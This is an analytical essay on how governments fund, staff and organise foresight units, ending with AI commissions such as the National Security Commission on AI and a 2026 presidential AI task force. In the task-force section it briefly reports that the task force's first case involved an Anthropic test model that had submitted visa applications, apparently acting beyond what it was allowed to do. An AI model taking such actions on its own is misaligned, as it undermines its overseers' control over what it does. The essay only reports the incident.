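Neither the American defence reviews nor New Zealand's long-term briefings had a strong link to the budget. One remedy is to link foresight closely to budgeting, risk management and strategic reviews, as the National Academy of Public Administration wants American agencies to do.

A foresight unit can be linked to the budget in two ways. Its work can affect how the government spends money, and the government can give it a more or less secure income. A unit can easily have one link without the other. Britain's Programme Analysis and Review examined large spending programmes from inside the Treasury but lasted only eight years. Sitra, Finland's innovation fund, has had its own capital since 1967 but cannot tell any ministry what to spend.

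### Where long-range work can enter

The British government allocates money to departments in spending reviews, usually for several years at a time. Departments then write plans setting out their priorities and how they will measure progress, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2024). The Treasury adjusts taxes at the annual budget, and departments later account to Parliament for what they spent.

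Long-range work probably has most effect before the spending review, while officials are still choosing the assumptions about population, energy prices or disease that determine how much each department seems to need. Afterwards a department can usually only move money between its own programmes. If it spends £10 billion a year and £9.5 billion of that goes on salaries, pensions and signed contracts, the recommendations in a foresight paper that arrives after the review must compete with colleagues' existing plans for the remaining £500 million. If the paper arrived a year earlier, it might change the department's total budget.

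The Pentagon has a more elaborate four-stage cycle, which dates from Robert McNamara's time as secretary of defense in the 1960s. In planning, officials turn the defence strategy into guidance for the armed services. In programming, each service proposes what to buy over the next five years, and the secretary's analysts challenge the proposals. In budgeting, officials price the first year in detail for the White House and Congress, and in execution they check how the services spent the money. More than two years can pass between the guidance and the first spending.

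Foresight fits naturally into the planning stage, but the services compete for money mostly during programming. Guidance to prepare for a long war in the Pacific does not determine how many fighter jets the Air Force should give up to do so. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the whole system, partly to tie budgets more closely to strategy.

### Programme Analysis and Review

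Edward Heath's advisers wanted something like McNamara's system for Britain. An insider writing in The Spectator (2005) called Programme Analysis and Review a home-grown version of it. Davis's *Prime Ministers & Civil Service Reform 1960-74* uses government files to show how far the scheme drifted from what the Conservatives had planned in opposition. They had wanted to ask whether the state should be running a programme at all. Civil servants turned this into a review of long-term policy, which also suited the Treasury because its five-year spending plans were too short to cover Concorde and most big weapons.

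The Treasury, the Central Policy Review Staff and the departments chose the topics together, and ministers approved them. Officials in the department concerned did most of the work. Ministers received their report along with a short paper from the Review Staff suggesting what they might decide. The first list, in March 1971, had 11 topics. Nine of them had spending figures, which totalled about £1.2 billion, including £500 million on higher education, £350 million on health and social care for the elderly and £30 million on public transport outside towns.

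Foresight ought to influence large, slow-moving programmes like these, but outsiders could not tell whether the reviews changed any of them. Successive governments refused to publish the reviews or even identify them, according to Hansard's *Programme Analysis Reviews*. Insiders were mostly unimpressed. Sir John Hunt, who became cabinet secretary in 1973, thought the reviews made a lot of work and produced few results. Sir Douglas Wass, who ran the Treasury from 1974 to 1983, was more sympathetic and called for an improved version after the scheme ended.

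The scheme had been weak from the start. Ministers were unenthusiastic when it first came to cabinet and backed it only at the third attempt. Few officials had the necessary skills, and the government was trying to hold down the size of the civil service. Lord Rothschild, whose Review Staff was supposed to drive the reviews, took little interest in them.

A change of policy did more damage. In 1972 Heath's government switched from saving money to raising spending for growth. David Howell, a minister who had helped plan the reforms, recalled that officials who had made their names by finding waste quickly fell out of favour. The government drew up a three-year programme of reviews in January 1973, but the delayed programme did not start until 1974, the year Heath lost office. High inflation then led the Treasury to replace much of its five-year planning with cash limits, so a scheme designed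 to extend that planning probably had less to offer.

Margaret Thatcher's government ended the scheme in November 1979. Ministers would instead examine particular activities each year with the help of Sir Derek Rayner (Hansard, 1979). Rayner, a Marks & Spencer executive, had first come to Whitehall in a team of businessmen that Heath recruited. His scrutinies mostly looked for cheaper ways of doing what the government already did. A minister could claim the savings while still in office, unlike the benefits of a review of what higher education would need in twenty years. The Treasury's more recent Office for Value for Money was closer to Rayner's model. HM Treasury's *OVfM Evaluation* describes it as a time-limited unit that looked for waste and scrutinised investment proposals for the 2025 spending review.

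### American guidance and Finnish timing

American agencies must publish a strategic plan near the start of each presidential term. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, tells them how to write it. OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2016) recommended foresight as one method, giving scanning, trend analysis and scenario planning as examples. The timetable made this advice more useful, because agencies had to draft their plans by June 2017, before submitting their budget requests that September.

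Foresight was still part of OMB's wider guidance in March 2024, according to Government Executive's *A new federal office to gameplan for future crises?* (2024). But OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025), the new version of the same section, does not mention it. The timetable is much the same, with full drafts due alongside the budget request. Agencies must now list outside factors that could affect their objectives, and OMB encourages them to manage the risks. Risk management usually involves working out what could go wrong with an agency's existing objectives, while foresight can also help an agency judge whether those objectives will still make sense. An agency may still set goals beyond the four-year minimum and use scenarios to choose them, but the section does not prompt it to.

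The 2016 advice was weak anyway, because it was optional and applied to the plan rather than the budget. OMB's *Policies, Laws, and Other General Requirements for Budget Estimates* (2024) requires agencies to keep their requests within levels that OMB gives them, so a scenario that called for a much larger programme would be hard to turn into a request. Agencies are also behind on compulsory work. A 2024 law requires them to hold strategic reviews of whether their programmes are contributing as planned, but GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) found that OMB and the agencies GAO examined had not yet fully met the law's requirements.

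In Finland, ministry officials prepare futures reviews at the end of each parliamentary term, timed to support the election and the formation of the next government, according to the Finnish Government's *Foresight and evaluations of governance policy*. The reviews are for whichever parties are about to negotiate a coalition. Ministers send a separate document, the Government Report on the Future, to parliament.

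Those negotiations are probably the best time in the Finnish budget cycle to influence spending. The parties agree a Government Programme, and the government then sets spending limits to match it, as the Finnish Government's *General Government Fiscal Plan 2026–2029* describes. Ministries have to draft their budget proposals within those limits. A proposal therefore has a good chance of four years' funding if it gets into the programme, and otherwise has to displace something else.

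Before the 2023 election, Finland's ministries published joint reviews (Finnish Government's *How do we guide Finland forward in the midst of global uncertainty*). Writing them jointly is a sensible precaution, since a ministry working alone has an interest in describing a future that would justify expanding it. But the negotiators of the government programme do not have to respond to the reviews, and it is hard to tell whether an idea in the finished programme came from officials, a party manifesto or a lobbyist. Despite the good timing, foresight is still not systematically tied to budgets, as ministries told the Committee for the Future.

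### Has foresight moved any money?

There is little evidence that foresight has changed a particular line of spending. The best documented case with a known sum is the £55 million for diagnostics that the British government linked to Foresight's report on infectious diseases, and even then the government might have provided the money without the report.

Flood defence involves more money, but Foresight's influence on the budget is less certain. Foresight published its report on flooding in 2004. In July 2007, ministers promised to raise spending on flood protection in England from about £600 million a year to £800 million by 2010–11. Severe floods had just hit the north, and they explain the timing at least as well as the report does. The report may have had more effect on how officials used the money than on how much they received.

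Convincing evidence that a foresight study changed a budget would need to include the government's planned spending before the study, the spending it adopted afterwards, and some reason to think that nothing else explains the difference. Finance ministries have the planned figures but seldom publish them by programme, so foresight may have influenced more spending than outsiders can see.

### Paying for the unit

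A foresight unit also needs an income of its own, and governments have used four main ways of providing one.

| Funding | Who can cut it | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, in any year | Legislators see what they are paying for | One hostile majority can end it | The US Office of Technology Assessment, defunded in 1995 |
| A line in a ministry's budget | The minister, often at short notice | Simple, and small enough to escape attention | Competes with the ministry's urgent work | The Office of Net Assessment, at $10 million to $20 million a year |
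| Multi-year funding | The finance ministry, usually when the period ends | The unit can hire for slow projects | A great deal depends on one negotiation | The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent fiscal forecaster |
| Endowment | The legislature, by changing the law | Income does not depend on a yearly decision | Expensive to set up, and easier to ignore | Sitra |

Finland's parliament created Sitra in 1967 to mark fifty years of independence. The fund began under the Bank of Finland and since 1991 has answered directly to parliament. It has capital of roughly €1 billion and spends a few tens of millions a year, mainly from the returns. Members of parliament supervise it but do not vote on its budget each year. It publishes regular surveys of long-term trends, trains politicians and officials, and pays for experiments. Sitra survived Finland's deep recession of the early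 1990s, when a unit that relied on an annual grant would have been very vulnerable to cuts. Its endowment may explain this, but so may its founding law and its financing of new companies, which gives it more supporters than a unit that only writes reports.

An endowment must equal the unit's yearly cost divided by the return the unit can spend after inflation. At a return of 3%, a unit costing £1.5 million a year would need £50 million, and the Office of Net Assessment would have needed roughly $330 million to $670 million.

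An endowment is meant to remove the yearly opportunity to cut the unit, but a finance ministry can fairly object that a government in debt has to borrow the capital, and that the interest may cost about as much as the grant it replaces. The harder question is whether a legislature should give up that yearly opportunity. An endowed unit that does poor work can carry on for decades, while an annual vote at least makes somebody ask what it has produced. An endowment also doesn't make ministers listen. Sitra has to win their attention through its training and projects, because no minister needs its approval for anything.

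### How close to the finance ministry?

Supporters of close links argue that advice matters when it affects money. The British reviews lend this some support, since Davis finds that departments took them seriously once the Treasury was running them. A finance ministry also sees all of a government's spending at once, so it can compare a hospital with a flood barrier, which the health ministry cannot do.

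The same history shows the drawbacks of a link to the budget. The Treasury liked the idea of the reviews but did not want the Civil Service Department, which managed government staff, to run them, and it soon ran them alone. The Review Staff sometimes concluded that a programme deserved more money, which annoyed Treasury officials, who nearly always wanted less spending. Departments probably had little reason to be frank about a weak programme when the Treasury could use the admission against them. Rothschild also asked to attend a cabinet committee on prices and incomes, but Heath's most senior officials advised against it because it would make others jealous, including the head of the Treasury. Ten years later his old unit joined a dispute over spending with the 1982 paper that leaked.

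Distance from the Treasury also helped when the Treasury's forecasts were wrong. In September 1971 Sir David Barran of Shell warned Heath that Middle Eastern producers might hold back oil. Rothschild took up the warning and expected the price to triple, whereas the Treasury thought oil would probably become cheaper relative to other goods. In 1974 the price nearly tripled, rising by 185% in real terms. A foresight unit inside the Treasury would have found it much harder to contradict the Treasury's forecast in front of the prime minister. This is only one forecast, and Rothschild had a well-informed friend in the oil industry. But a finance ministry's long-run assumptions affect every department's budget, and few people are in a position to challenge them.

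Much of the disagreement comes from confusing early access to budget decisions with control by the finance ministry. Finland's futures reviews reach the people who set spending limits before they do so, and every ministry contributes, so the finance ministry does not control their content. A government could go further by funding its foresight unit from outside the finance ministry's budget, letting the unit submit its assumptions before each spending review, and requiring the finance ministry to publish its reasons for using different ones. The unit could then stay out of most arguments about money, because it would give its view on the price of oil or the number of pensioners, not on whose programme to cut.

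## Staff rotation and networks across ministries

A foresight unit with secure funding and a hearing before each spending review still needs people in the ministries who know how to use its scenarios. Governments try to develop such people through secondment, in which officials work in the unit for a few years and then return to their ministries.

An official who returns to her ministry after working in the unit can read its next paper without much explanation and knows whom to call about it. She may also speak up for the unit when a new minister asks what it is for. The colleague who replaces her brings news of his own ministry's problems, which a small central unit would otherwise hear about late. If a government closes the unit, people who can do the work remain in other ministries.

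Rotation alone spreads foresight skills slowly. A unit of twelve whose staff stay for three years sends about four people back to ministries each year, or forty in a decade. Across fifteen ministries, that is fewer than three each, and some of the forty will have left government. Units therefore often add training courses and networks, which reach far more officials but teach each of them much less.

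### Singapore's futures community

In 2014, the Centre for Strategic Futures' team included people from pre-school policy, foreign affairs and defence, along with a former schoolteacher and a former journalist. Some staff leave and later return. According to the centre, its current head first joined in 2013, then worked at the trade ministry and a university before coming back.

With the national security secretariat and a consultancy, the centre listed twelve skills that a government futurist needs. Four concern foresight itself, such as knowing the methods and making contacts. Five concern getting the results used, including understanding a ministry's day-to-day problems, which a secondee already does. The centre teaches officials from other agencies in its FutureCraft courses at the Civil Service College. In one earlier course, people with at least a year's experience compared the obstacles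 they had met. The courses are still running, with a session in May 2026, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *FutureCraft*.

People who learn foresight can also practise it elsewhere in government. ETHOS's *The Future of Futures* (2010), an article in the civil service's journal, lists futures groups for trade and industry, defence and national security, and a team in the community ministry that worked project by project. The units differed widely in skill and size. The article proposes that the government map what each could do, so that they could help one another instead of each buying similar systems.

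Deputy secretaries meet in the Strategic Futures Network, which the Head of the Civil Service chaired in 2014. The network met every two months then and now meets quarterly, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Networks*. Junior officers have their own meeting, the Sandbox, where they show one another unfinished projects.

The network may be most useful for matching questions with ministries that want the answers. After the centre's second round of horizon scanning, 26 agencies rated each issue by how much it would affect them and how ready they were to deal with it. The centre then took up issues that several agencies had rated high in impact and low in preparedness, working on each with an agency that wanted policy options. The manpower ministry, for example, joined the centre's study of automation. According to the centre, some agencies began work on an issue simply because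 they had been made to rate it.

### Networks without a strong centre

Finland spreads its foresight work more widely. A joint working group links the ministries, a steering group oversees the work, and the National Foresight Network includes regions, researchers and companies. Through work on the joint Government Report on the Future, each ministry also gains someone who has built a scenario.

Insiders are less impressed than foreign admirers. At a Long-term governance hub workshop, one participant complained that the activity stays "within a small circle", and another said the government is weak at collaborating, both internally and with outsiders. National and regional foresight remain largely disconnected. The hub wants the networks to admit many more people who are not futurists.

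The European Union built its own network in 2021. Each member state named a minister for the future, usually somebody who already had another portfolio, and senior officials meet between the ministers' meetings. They compare national work and contribute to the European Commission's foresight reports, but they cannot commit any government to anything. Membership may help a national unit survive because other governments expect somebody to turn up, which is probably also why Nordic cooperation outlasted the rest of the Swedish minister's portfolio. The network is too new to have shown this effect.

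In the United States, a foresight network formed without a central office. The Federal Foresight Community of Interest, a forum for officials across agencies, had reached its fifth year by 2019 (Government Executive, *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five*). *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* drew on interviews with people doing foresight in 19 agencies. Many wanted a hub to coordinate them, according to First Branch Forecast's summary, *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020). The CIA relied on longtime employees with close relationships to senior leaders rather than on rotating staff.

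Foresight can apparently survive in government without a central unit. The closest thing to a test is the United States, where agencies have practised foresight since the 1980s. *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* (Scoblic, 2021) found that only informal networks connected the programmes and that they influenced policy intermittently. Scoblic proposed a presidential advisory board with a rotating staff of seconded officials, but thought the president's support would matter more than the board's form.

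Ideas travel along these networks, sometimes almost word for word. The manager of the Coast Guard's foresight programme told the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2017) that its mission was "a strategically agile Coast Guard prepared to manage a complex and fast-changing environment". The vision of Singapore's centre is nearly the same, with "public service" in place of "Coast Guard". One probably borrowed from the other, which suggests that futurists read one another. It is harder to establish whether anyone else reads them.

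### The Coast Guard's Evergreen programme

The US Coast Guard is a military service that also rescues sailors, polices the sea and inspects ships. In 1998 its leaders worried that they were neglecting the long term, so they hired a consultancy to help write five scenarios for 2020, in an exercise called Long View. A successor, Evergreen, followed in 2003, and the service has repeated it roughly every four years since.

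The cycle follows the term of the commandant, who heads the service. Each new commandant can choose the next set of scenarios early on, according to Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen*. The commandant therefore has a stake in the work, whereas Thatcher and Cameron never had one in the units they closed.

The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) describes a cycle in which a core team of 12 to 20 officers, enlisted members and civilians interviews experts and looks for large forces outside the service's control. The third cycle used four: the strength of the American economy, whether disruptions would be familiar or novel, the size of the federal government's role, and how freely people and goods could move. Each could go two ways, which gave 16 possible worlds, and the leaders picked five. Workshop groups then work out what the service would need in each world and test their proposals with the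 groups working on the others. The team keeps the proposals that help, or at least do no harm, in every world. In the second cycle, 60 draft strategies from the senior leaders' workshop became 13.

Core team members serve for at least a year, and preferably two, before their next posting. By 2013 more than 600 people had contributed to the exercises, including some from other agencies and companies.

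Evergreen has outlasted seven commandants and the service's move from the transport department to Homeland Security. Its sixth cycle faced a harder test when the Trump administration dismissed Linda Fagan in January 2025, more than a year before her term as commandant was due to end. War games run for the programme had helped Fagan, who became commandant in 2022, to develop her vision, according to RAND's *Paratus Futurum*. The next games had tested her strategy against futures that the players learned about only partway through. Evergreen continued after her dismissal. Shapiro (2025), in *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*, reported in August 2025 that staff were about to brief the new leadership on Antarctica, space, the seabed and hostile acts short of war. They planned to feed the results into Force Design 2028, the service's overhaul, and to start the next cycle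 in October 2027.

### Do alumni carry the work with them?

The Coast Guard calls the core team the main way its foresight skills spread, because members take them to their next assignments. The best evidence for this is how leaders' response to the exercises changed. The service adopted Long View's strategies unevenly, largely because they were not tied to the budget. Evergreen's first cycle also had little immediate effect, and one senior officer admitted, "We didn't quite have the courage to follow (or believe in) our own judgment." By the second cycle, many admirals and senior executives had taken part in an earlier workshop, and the leadership was much more receptive. Participants in the first cycle also kept in touch informally and discussed news relevant to their scenarios.

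This is what one would expect if alumni mattered, but other things had changed too. The commandant was supportive, and the attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina had left the service tired of reacting to events. Also, the account comes from a Coast Guard publication meant to promote Evergreen.

Scoblic studied Evergreen as an outsider, first in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from the Future* (2020), and then in his report on federal agencies. He found that the repeated exercises made people in the Coast Guard think more about the future and helped them act in the present. The exercises were cheap, and even sceptics saw some value in them. But a qualitative study of one organisation cannot show what the service would have done without Evergreen.

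James Valentine, a retired Coast Guard commander, reached a much gloomier conclusion in CNAS's *The Coast Guard* (2022). He scored eight of the service's strategy documents for signs of strategic thinking, and none got more than three out of 15, while the Marine Corps commandant's guidance got all 15. The gap is probably exaggerated, because Valentine devised the scale and did the scoring himself, and he compared papers on single subjects such as fishing with a general's statement of his whole vision. He also interviewed only six officers. His stronger evidence is a quoted finding by RAND researchers in 2020 that Evergreen had no robust connection to the service's budget process.

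Valentine also points out that the Coast Guard does not identify or reward strategic thinkers, or give them a career path. That could cancel much of the benefit of rotation, because an officer who returns from Evergreen keen to discuss the 2040s still depends for promotion on superiors who value quick responses to emergencies.

Evergreen's work on melting ice prompted the Coast Guard in 2005 to prepare more for Arctic missions, according to Government Executive. But in 2016 the GAO found that the Coast Guard could not tell whether its Arctic strategy, then three years old, was working.

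Nobody seems to have tracked where former core team members went or whether they decided anything differently. Even with such a record, the effect of serving on the team would be hard to judge. The Coast Guard picks members partly for their ability to think strategically, so they might have looked further ahead than their colleagues anyway. A fairer test would also follow officers who narrowly missed selection.

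### The costs of moving people around

Rotation keeps a unit inexperienced. If everyone stays for three years and departures are evenly spread, the average member has been there for 18 months, compared with five years under ten-year postings. To retain experience, Evergreen asks some members to stay for part of the next cycle and rehires consultants who know the method, which leaves some of its institutional knowledge outside government. Singapore's centre has instead created specialist posts, with skill levels from beginner to expert, so that some people can make a career of foresight.

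Secondees may also be cautious about criticizing their home ministries. An official who will return to the transport ministry next year has a good reason to soften her criticism of its road forecasts, even if nobody there has pressured her. Researchers do not appear to have measured this effect, but it very likely exists. A unit can keep secondees away from their own ministry's subjects, but then it loses the inside knowledge it borrowed them for. The outsiders in Britain's Central Policy Review Staff had less reason to fear offending a department.

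Networks have a different weakness. They can meet for years without deciding anything. Like Finland's Committee for the Future, they cost little and seldom threaten anyone. Singapore's network had the advantage of being chaired by the Head of the Civil Service, who could ask a deputy secretary what her ministry had done about an issue. The American forum has nobody in that position.

### When the subject needs specialists

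Rotating staff and maintaining networks across ministries are harder when the work needs scarce technical knowledge. A bright generalist can learn scenario planning in months, and ministries have plenty of bright generalists. The U.S. Coast Guard concedes that Evergreen offers little guidance on what its next ship should look like, only on the demands that ship might face. An office assessing advanced AI would often have to examine the technology itself. It would need people who could judge whether a test of a new model measures what the developer claims, and few governments employ many of them.

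Short postings waste such people. If a newcomer needs two years to become fully useful, a three-year posting yields one fully useful year and a ten-year posting yields eight. The office may also be unable to replace someone who leaves. She is more likely to join an AI company, which would pay her far more, than a line ministry, which would have little use for her skills. The office would then not gain the informed reader in a ministry that rotation is supposed to provide. Colleagues hoping to follow her would have a reason to be gentle with the companies they assess, just as a transport official has with the transport ministry.

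Technical knowledge also goes out of date faster than methods do. Singapore's study of automation drew on a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who expected work needing originality to be hard to automate. If an official had given the education ministry advice based on that finding in 2014, it would have been poor advice within ten years, once software could write and draw. Most specialists would have agreed with the paper at the time, but people who stayed close to the field would have noticed sooner that the advice needed changing.

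Valentine cites research suggesting that specialists outperform generalists when a field is changing quickly, and he wants the Coast Guard to let a few officers spend their whole careers in one subject in return for accepting a ceiling on their rank. An AI office could keep its technical staff for many years and borrow generalists from the ministries for two or three. The specialists would judge what the systems can do, and the generalists would work out what that meant for schools or tax revenue and report back to their ministries. The specialists would still need career prospects after ten years, and an office of a dozen people has very few senior posts.

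## Temporary commissions and standing offices for AI strategy

A temporary commission borrows well-known people for a year or two, so it doesn't have to offer them careers and avoids the staffing problem that an office of specialists would face. The United States has already had one such commission on AI. In October 2026, Donald Trump set up an AI task force and gave it 120 days to report.

### What a commission can and cannot do

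The former head of a large company will rarely take a job in a government office, but may well agree to sit on a commission for a few days a month. Members like this can reach ministers directly and get findings into the newspapers. If members from both parties sign the same text, politicians on either side can vote for its proposals without adopting the other side's idea. Because commissioners have a single task and a deadline, they can also draft legislation, which foresight units seldom do.

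The drawbacks begin when the commission dissolves. Nobody updates the report, checks whether agencies did what they promised, or answers critics. The staff move to other jobs and take with them their knowledge of why members chose one option over another. There is also no one to correct a bad forecast, as a standing office can do the following year.

Agreement also has a drawback, because members who disagree about priorities can most easily sign a text that includes everyone's. The outside panels on American defence reviews tended to do this.

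### When commissions change policy

The political scientist Jordan Tama did the main systematic study of whether such commissions change policy. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), he examined about fifty American national security commissions from the 1980s onwards. He measured success by whether a commission's main proposals led to policy changes, and interviewed people involved to judge whether the commission had helped cause them. Commissions did better when they were formed after a disaster or scandal rather than in quiet times, and when their mandate was narrow.

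Both findings make sense. After a crisis, politicians need to be seen to act, and a report signed by members of both parties gives them something to enact. A narrow mandate makes agreement easier and produces proposals specific enough to carry out. The finding about crises is harder to interpret because a government would probably have changed something after a disaster even without a commission. Tama's interviews only partly solve this problem.

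Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. She argues that Congress is unprepared and that the heads of the leading AI companies are themselves warning of catastrophe. She cites as precedents the Aspin–Brown Commission, on which she served and which reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War, and the 9/11 Commission.

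Of the two precedents, the 9/11 Commission led to much more change. It reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies under a new director of national intelligence, largely as the commission had proposed. Aspin–Brown reported in 1996, when there was much less public pressure. On Tama's findings, public alarm would help an AI commission, but the broad mandate Baird proposes, to work out what the government's role in AI should be and how to organise it, would make success harder.

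### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through the defence act for fiscal 2019. It had 15 members, 12 chosen by members of Congress and the rest by the secretaries of defense and commerce. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. Yll Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official, ran a staff of several dozen.

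No government office could have hired these commissioners, but some of them had a commercial interest in the commission's advice. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sought the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud computing contract while their executives were advising the government to use more AI. The commission also tried to work mostly in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, won court rulings in 2019 and 2020 that made it release records and open its meetings.

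The commission sent Congress recommendations in batches during 2020, in time for that year's defence act, and published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. In the report, it warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and it included draft text for laws and executive orders. The commission closed on 1 October 2021, the date Congress had set.

| Recommendation | What happened |
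|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Joint AI Center should report to the department's top leaders | Became law in January 2021. The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022 and moved that office down to an under secretary in 2025 |
| Large subsidies for making advanced chips in the United States | Became law in 2022 |
| Shared computing power and data for researchers | A 2021 law set up a task force to plan it, and a pilot began in 2024 |
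| A national technology foundation | In 2022 Congress added a technology directorate to the existing National Science Foundation instead |
| A White House technology council led by the vice president | Not created |
| An academy to train digital specialists for government | Not created |
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | Not reached |

Of the seven proposals in the table, two became law more or less as the commission had asked, two survived in a reduced form and three lapsed. All seven were among the proposals that would have made the biggest changes. The adoption rate for all the recommendations would be higher, because the report also proposed many small changes to defence and personnel rules, and Congress put a good number of them into its next defence acts.

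The successes are also hard to credit to the commission alone. Chip companies, the Commerce Department and many members of Congress wanted the subsidies, and the 2021 chip shortage was more persuasive than any report could be. The change to the Joint AI Center is much easier to trace to the commission, since few people outside the Pentagon cared whom the centre reported to. But by 2025 that change had been undone in practice, and the commission, which had closed nearly four years earlier, could not defend it.

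Timing was a bigger problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after the commission closed. The final report had treated AI that generates text and images mainly as a source of disinformation, and no official body existed to revise it. Legislators who wanted to know what had changed since 2021 had to ask companies, think tanks or former commissioners.

Schmidt had foreseen some of this. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit funded by his own philanthropy, with Bajraktari as chief executive. It kept some of the commission's staff together, continued to press for its recommendations and published new work on generative AI in 2023. Unlike the commission, the project can update its advice, but it has no right to see official information. Schmidt also invests in AI companies, and CNBC reported in 2022 that he had made such investments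 while still chairing the commission. Readers of the project's advice would need to know this, just as readers of the commission's report needed to know who sold cloud services to the Pentagon.

### The Solarium Commission's scorecard

The same act of 2018 created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy for defending the country against serious cyber attacks. It took its name from an exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. Four of its 14 members were serving legislators, including its chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. Four others were senior officials, and six came from outside government.

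The Solarium Commission published its report in March 2020, with 82 recommendations and draft text for many of them. Its best-known proposal was a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House. Congress created the post in the defence act it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Some of Solarium's members already sat on the relevant committees, whereas the National Security Commission on AI had no serving legislators and so had to persuade people on those committees.

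Former commissioners and staff then formed a private successor, CSC 2.0, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Each year it publishes an assessment of each recommendation's status, such as fully implemented, nearing implementation, on track or blocked, so anyone can look up a proposal and dispute its status.

In 2024 the assessors rated nearly half of the original recommendations as fully implemented. In 2025 they rated only about a third that way, because cuts to staff and programmes at the agencies concerned had undone some of the earlier work. A list compiled when the commission dissolved would not have shown this decline. The assessors have a reason to be generous because they are marking progress on their own proposals, but they did report the decline. They also judge only whether the government did what they advised, not whether the country became harder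 to attack.

The 9/11 Commission's members also followed up through their own organisation, which in December 2005 graded the government on 41 subjects and gave it several Fs. All three commissions therefore relied on private money for follow-up, and they had it only because some members were rich or determined enough to arrange it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House did not publish details at first, so most of what is known about the charter comes from press reports.

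The charter names three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. The Force is to examine risks to sectors such as finance, energy and farming, and to consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds that it should settle what the federal government is responsible for.

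That is a very broad mandate for 120 days. The National Security Commission on AI had three years and a narrower subject. The reported topics also do not include a forecast of how capable AI will be in five or ten years, though standards for advanced models will be hard to write without one.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and the 120 days started then, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. They run out on 12 February 2027. In its account of the meeting, the White House said the Force itself was established for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. If so, the Force ends on the day its report is due, unless Trump extends it, which he can do without asking Congress. The administration does not appear to have published a budget or staff numbers. The leaders all have other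 demanding jobs, so officials on loan from their agencies are probably doing most of the work.

The Force has so far spent its time on committees and on companies' voluntary promises. CNA reported that Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Findings on jobs and the economy go to the Labor Department. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write the risk report, which covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably the same one. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

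The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Handling such incidents is useful, but the same officials also have to work on the report, and foresight units elsewhere have usually found that urgent work takes priority.

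On 3 December the Force's members met six companies that had signed the accord Trump brokered in September, in which they promised to control their models and have outsiders check them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by then. These commitments are the most concrete results so far. The deadlines all fall within the Force's 120 days, but most of the audits will take place later, and it is unclear who in government will read them.

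The Justice Department's own task force may last longer. The department has set it up to organise its AI cases and act as its main point of contact with the Force, according to National Law Review. As a group of prosecutors, it is better suited to punishing misuse than to judging where the technology is heading.

Unlike members of a commission, the Force's members can carry out much of what they recommend. Michael can build the reporting system for laboratories himself, while Schmidt's commission could only propose one. But the Force is less independent. Serving officials are unlikely to tell the president that his policy of avoiding regulation is mistaken, and without members from the opposition the Force cannot produce a bipartisan report.

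This matters more since the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. If the Force recommends a law requiring laboratories to report breaches, that law will need the votes of people the Force did not consult. Some of them are already sceptical. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, Hindustan Times reported.

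### Commissions without an end date

A commission can also be permanent. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affected national security. Each party's leader in each house appoints three of its 12 members to renewable two-year terms. The commission has a small permanent staff and a budget of about $4 million a year. It holds hearings and sends Congress a report with recommendations every autumn. It has kept working through several changes of party control in both houses. No single party leader can fill it with allies, and because terms are staggered, experienced members do not all leave at once.

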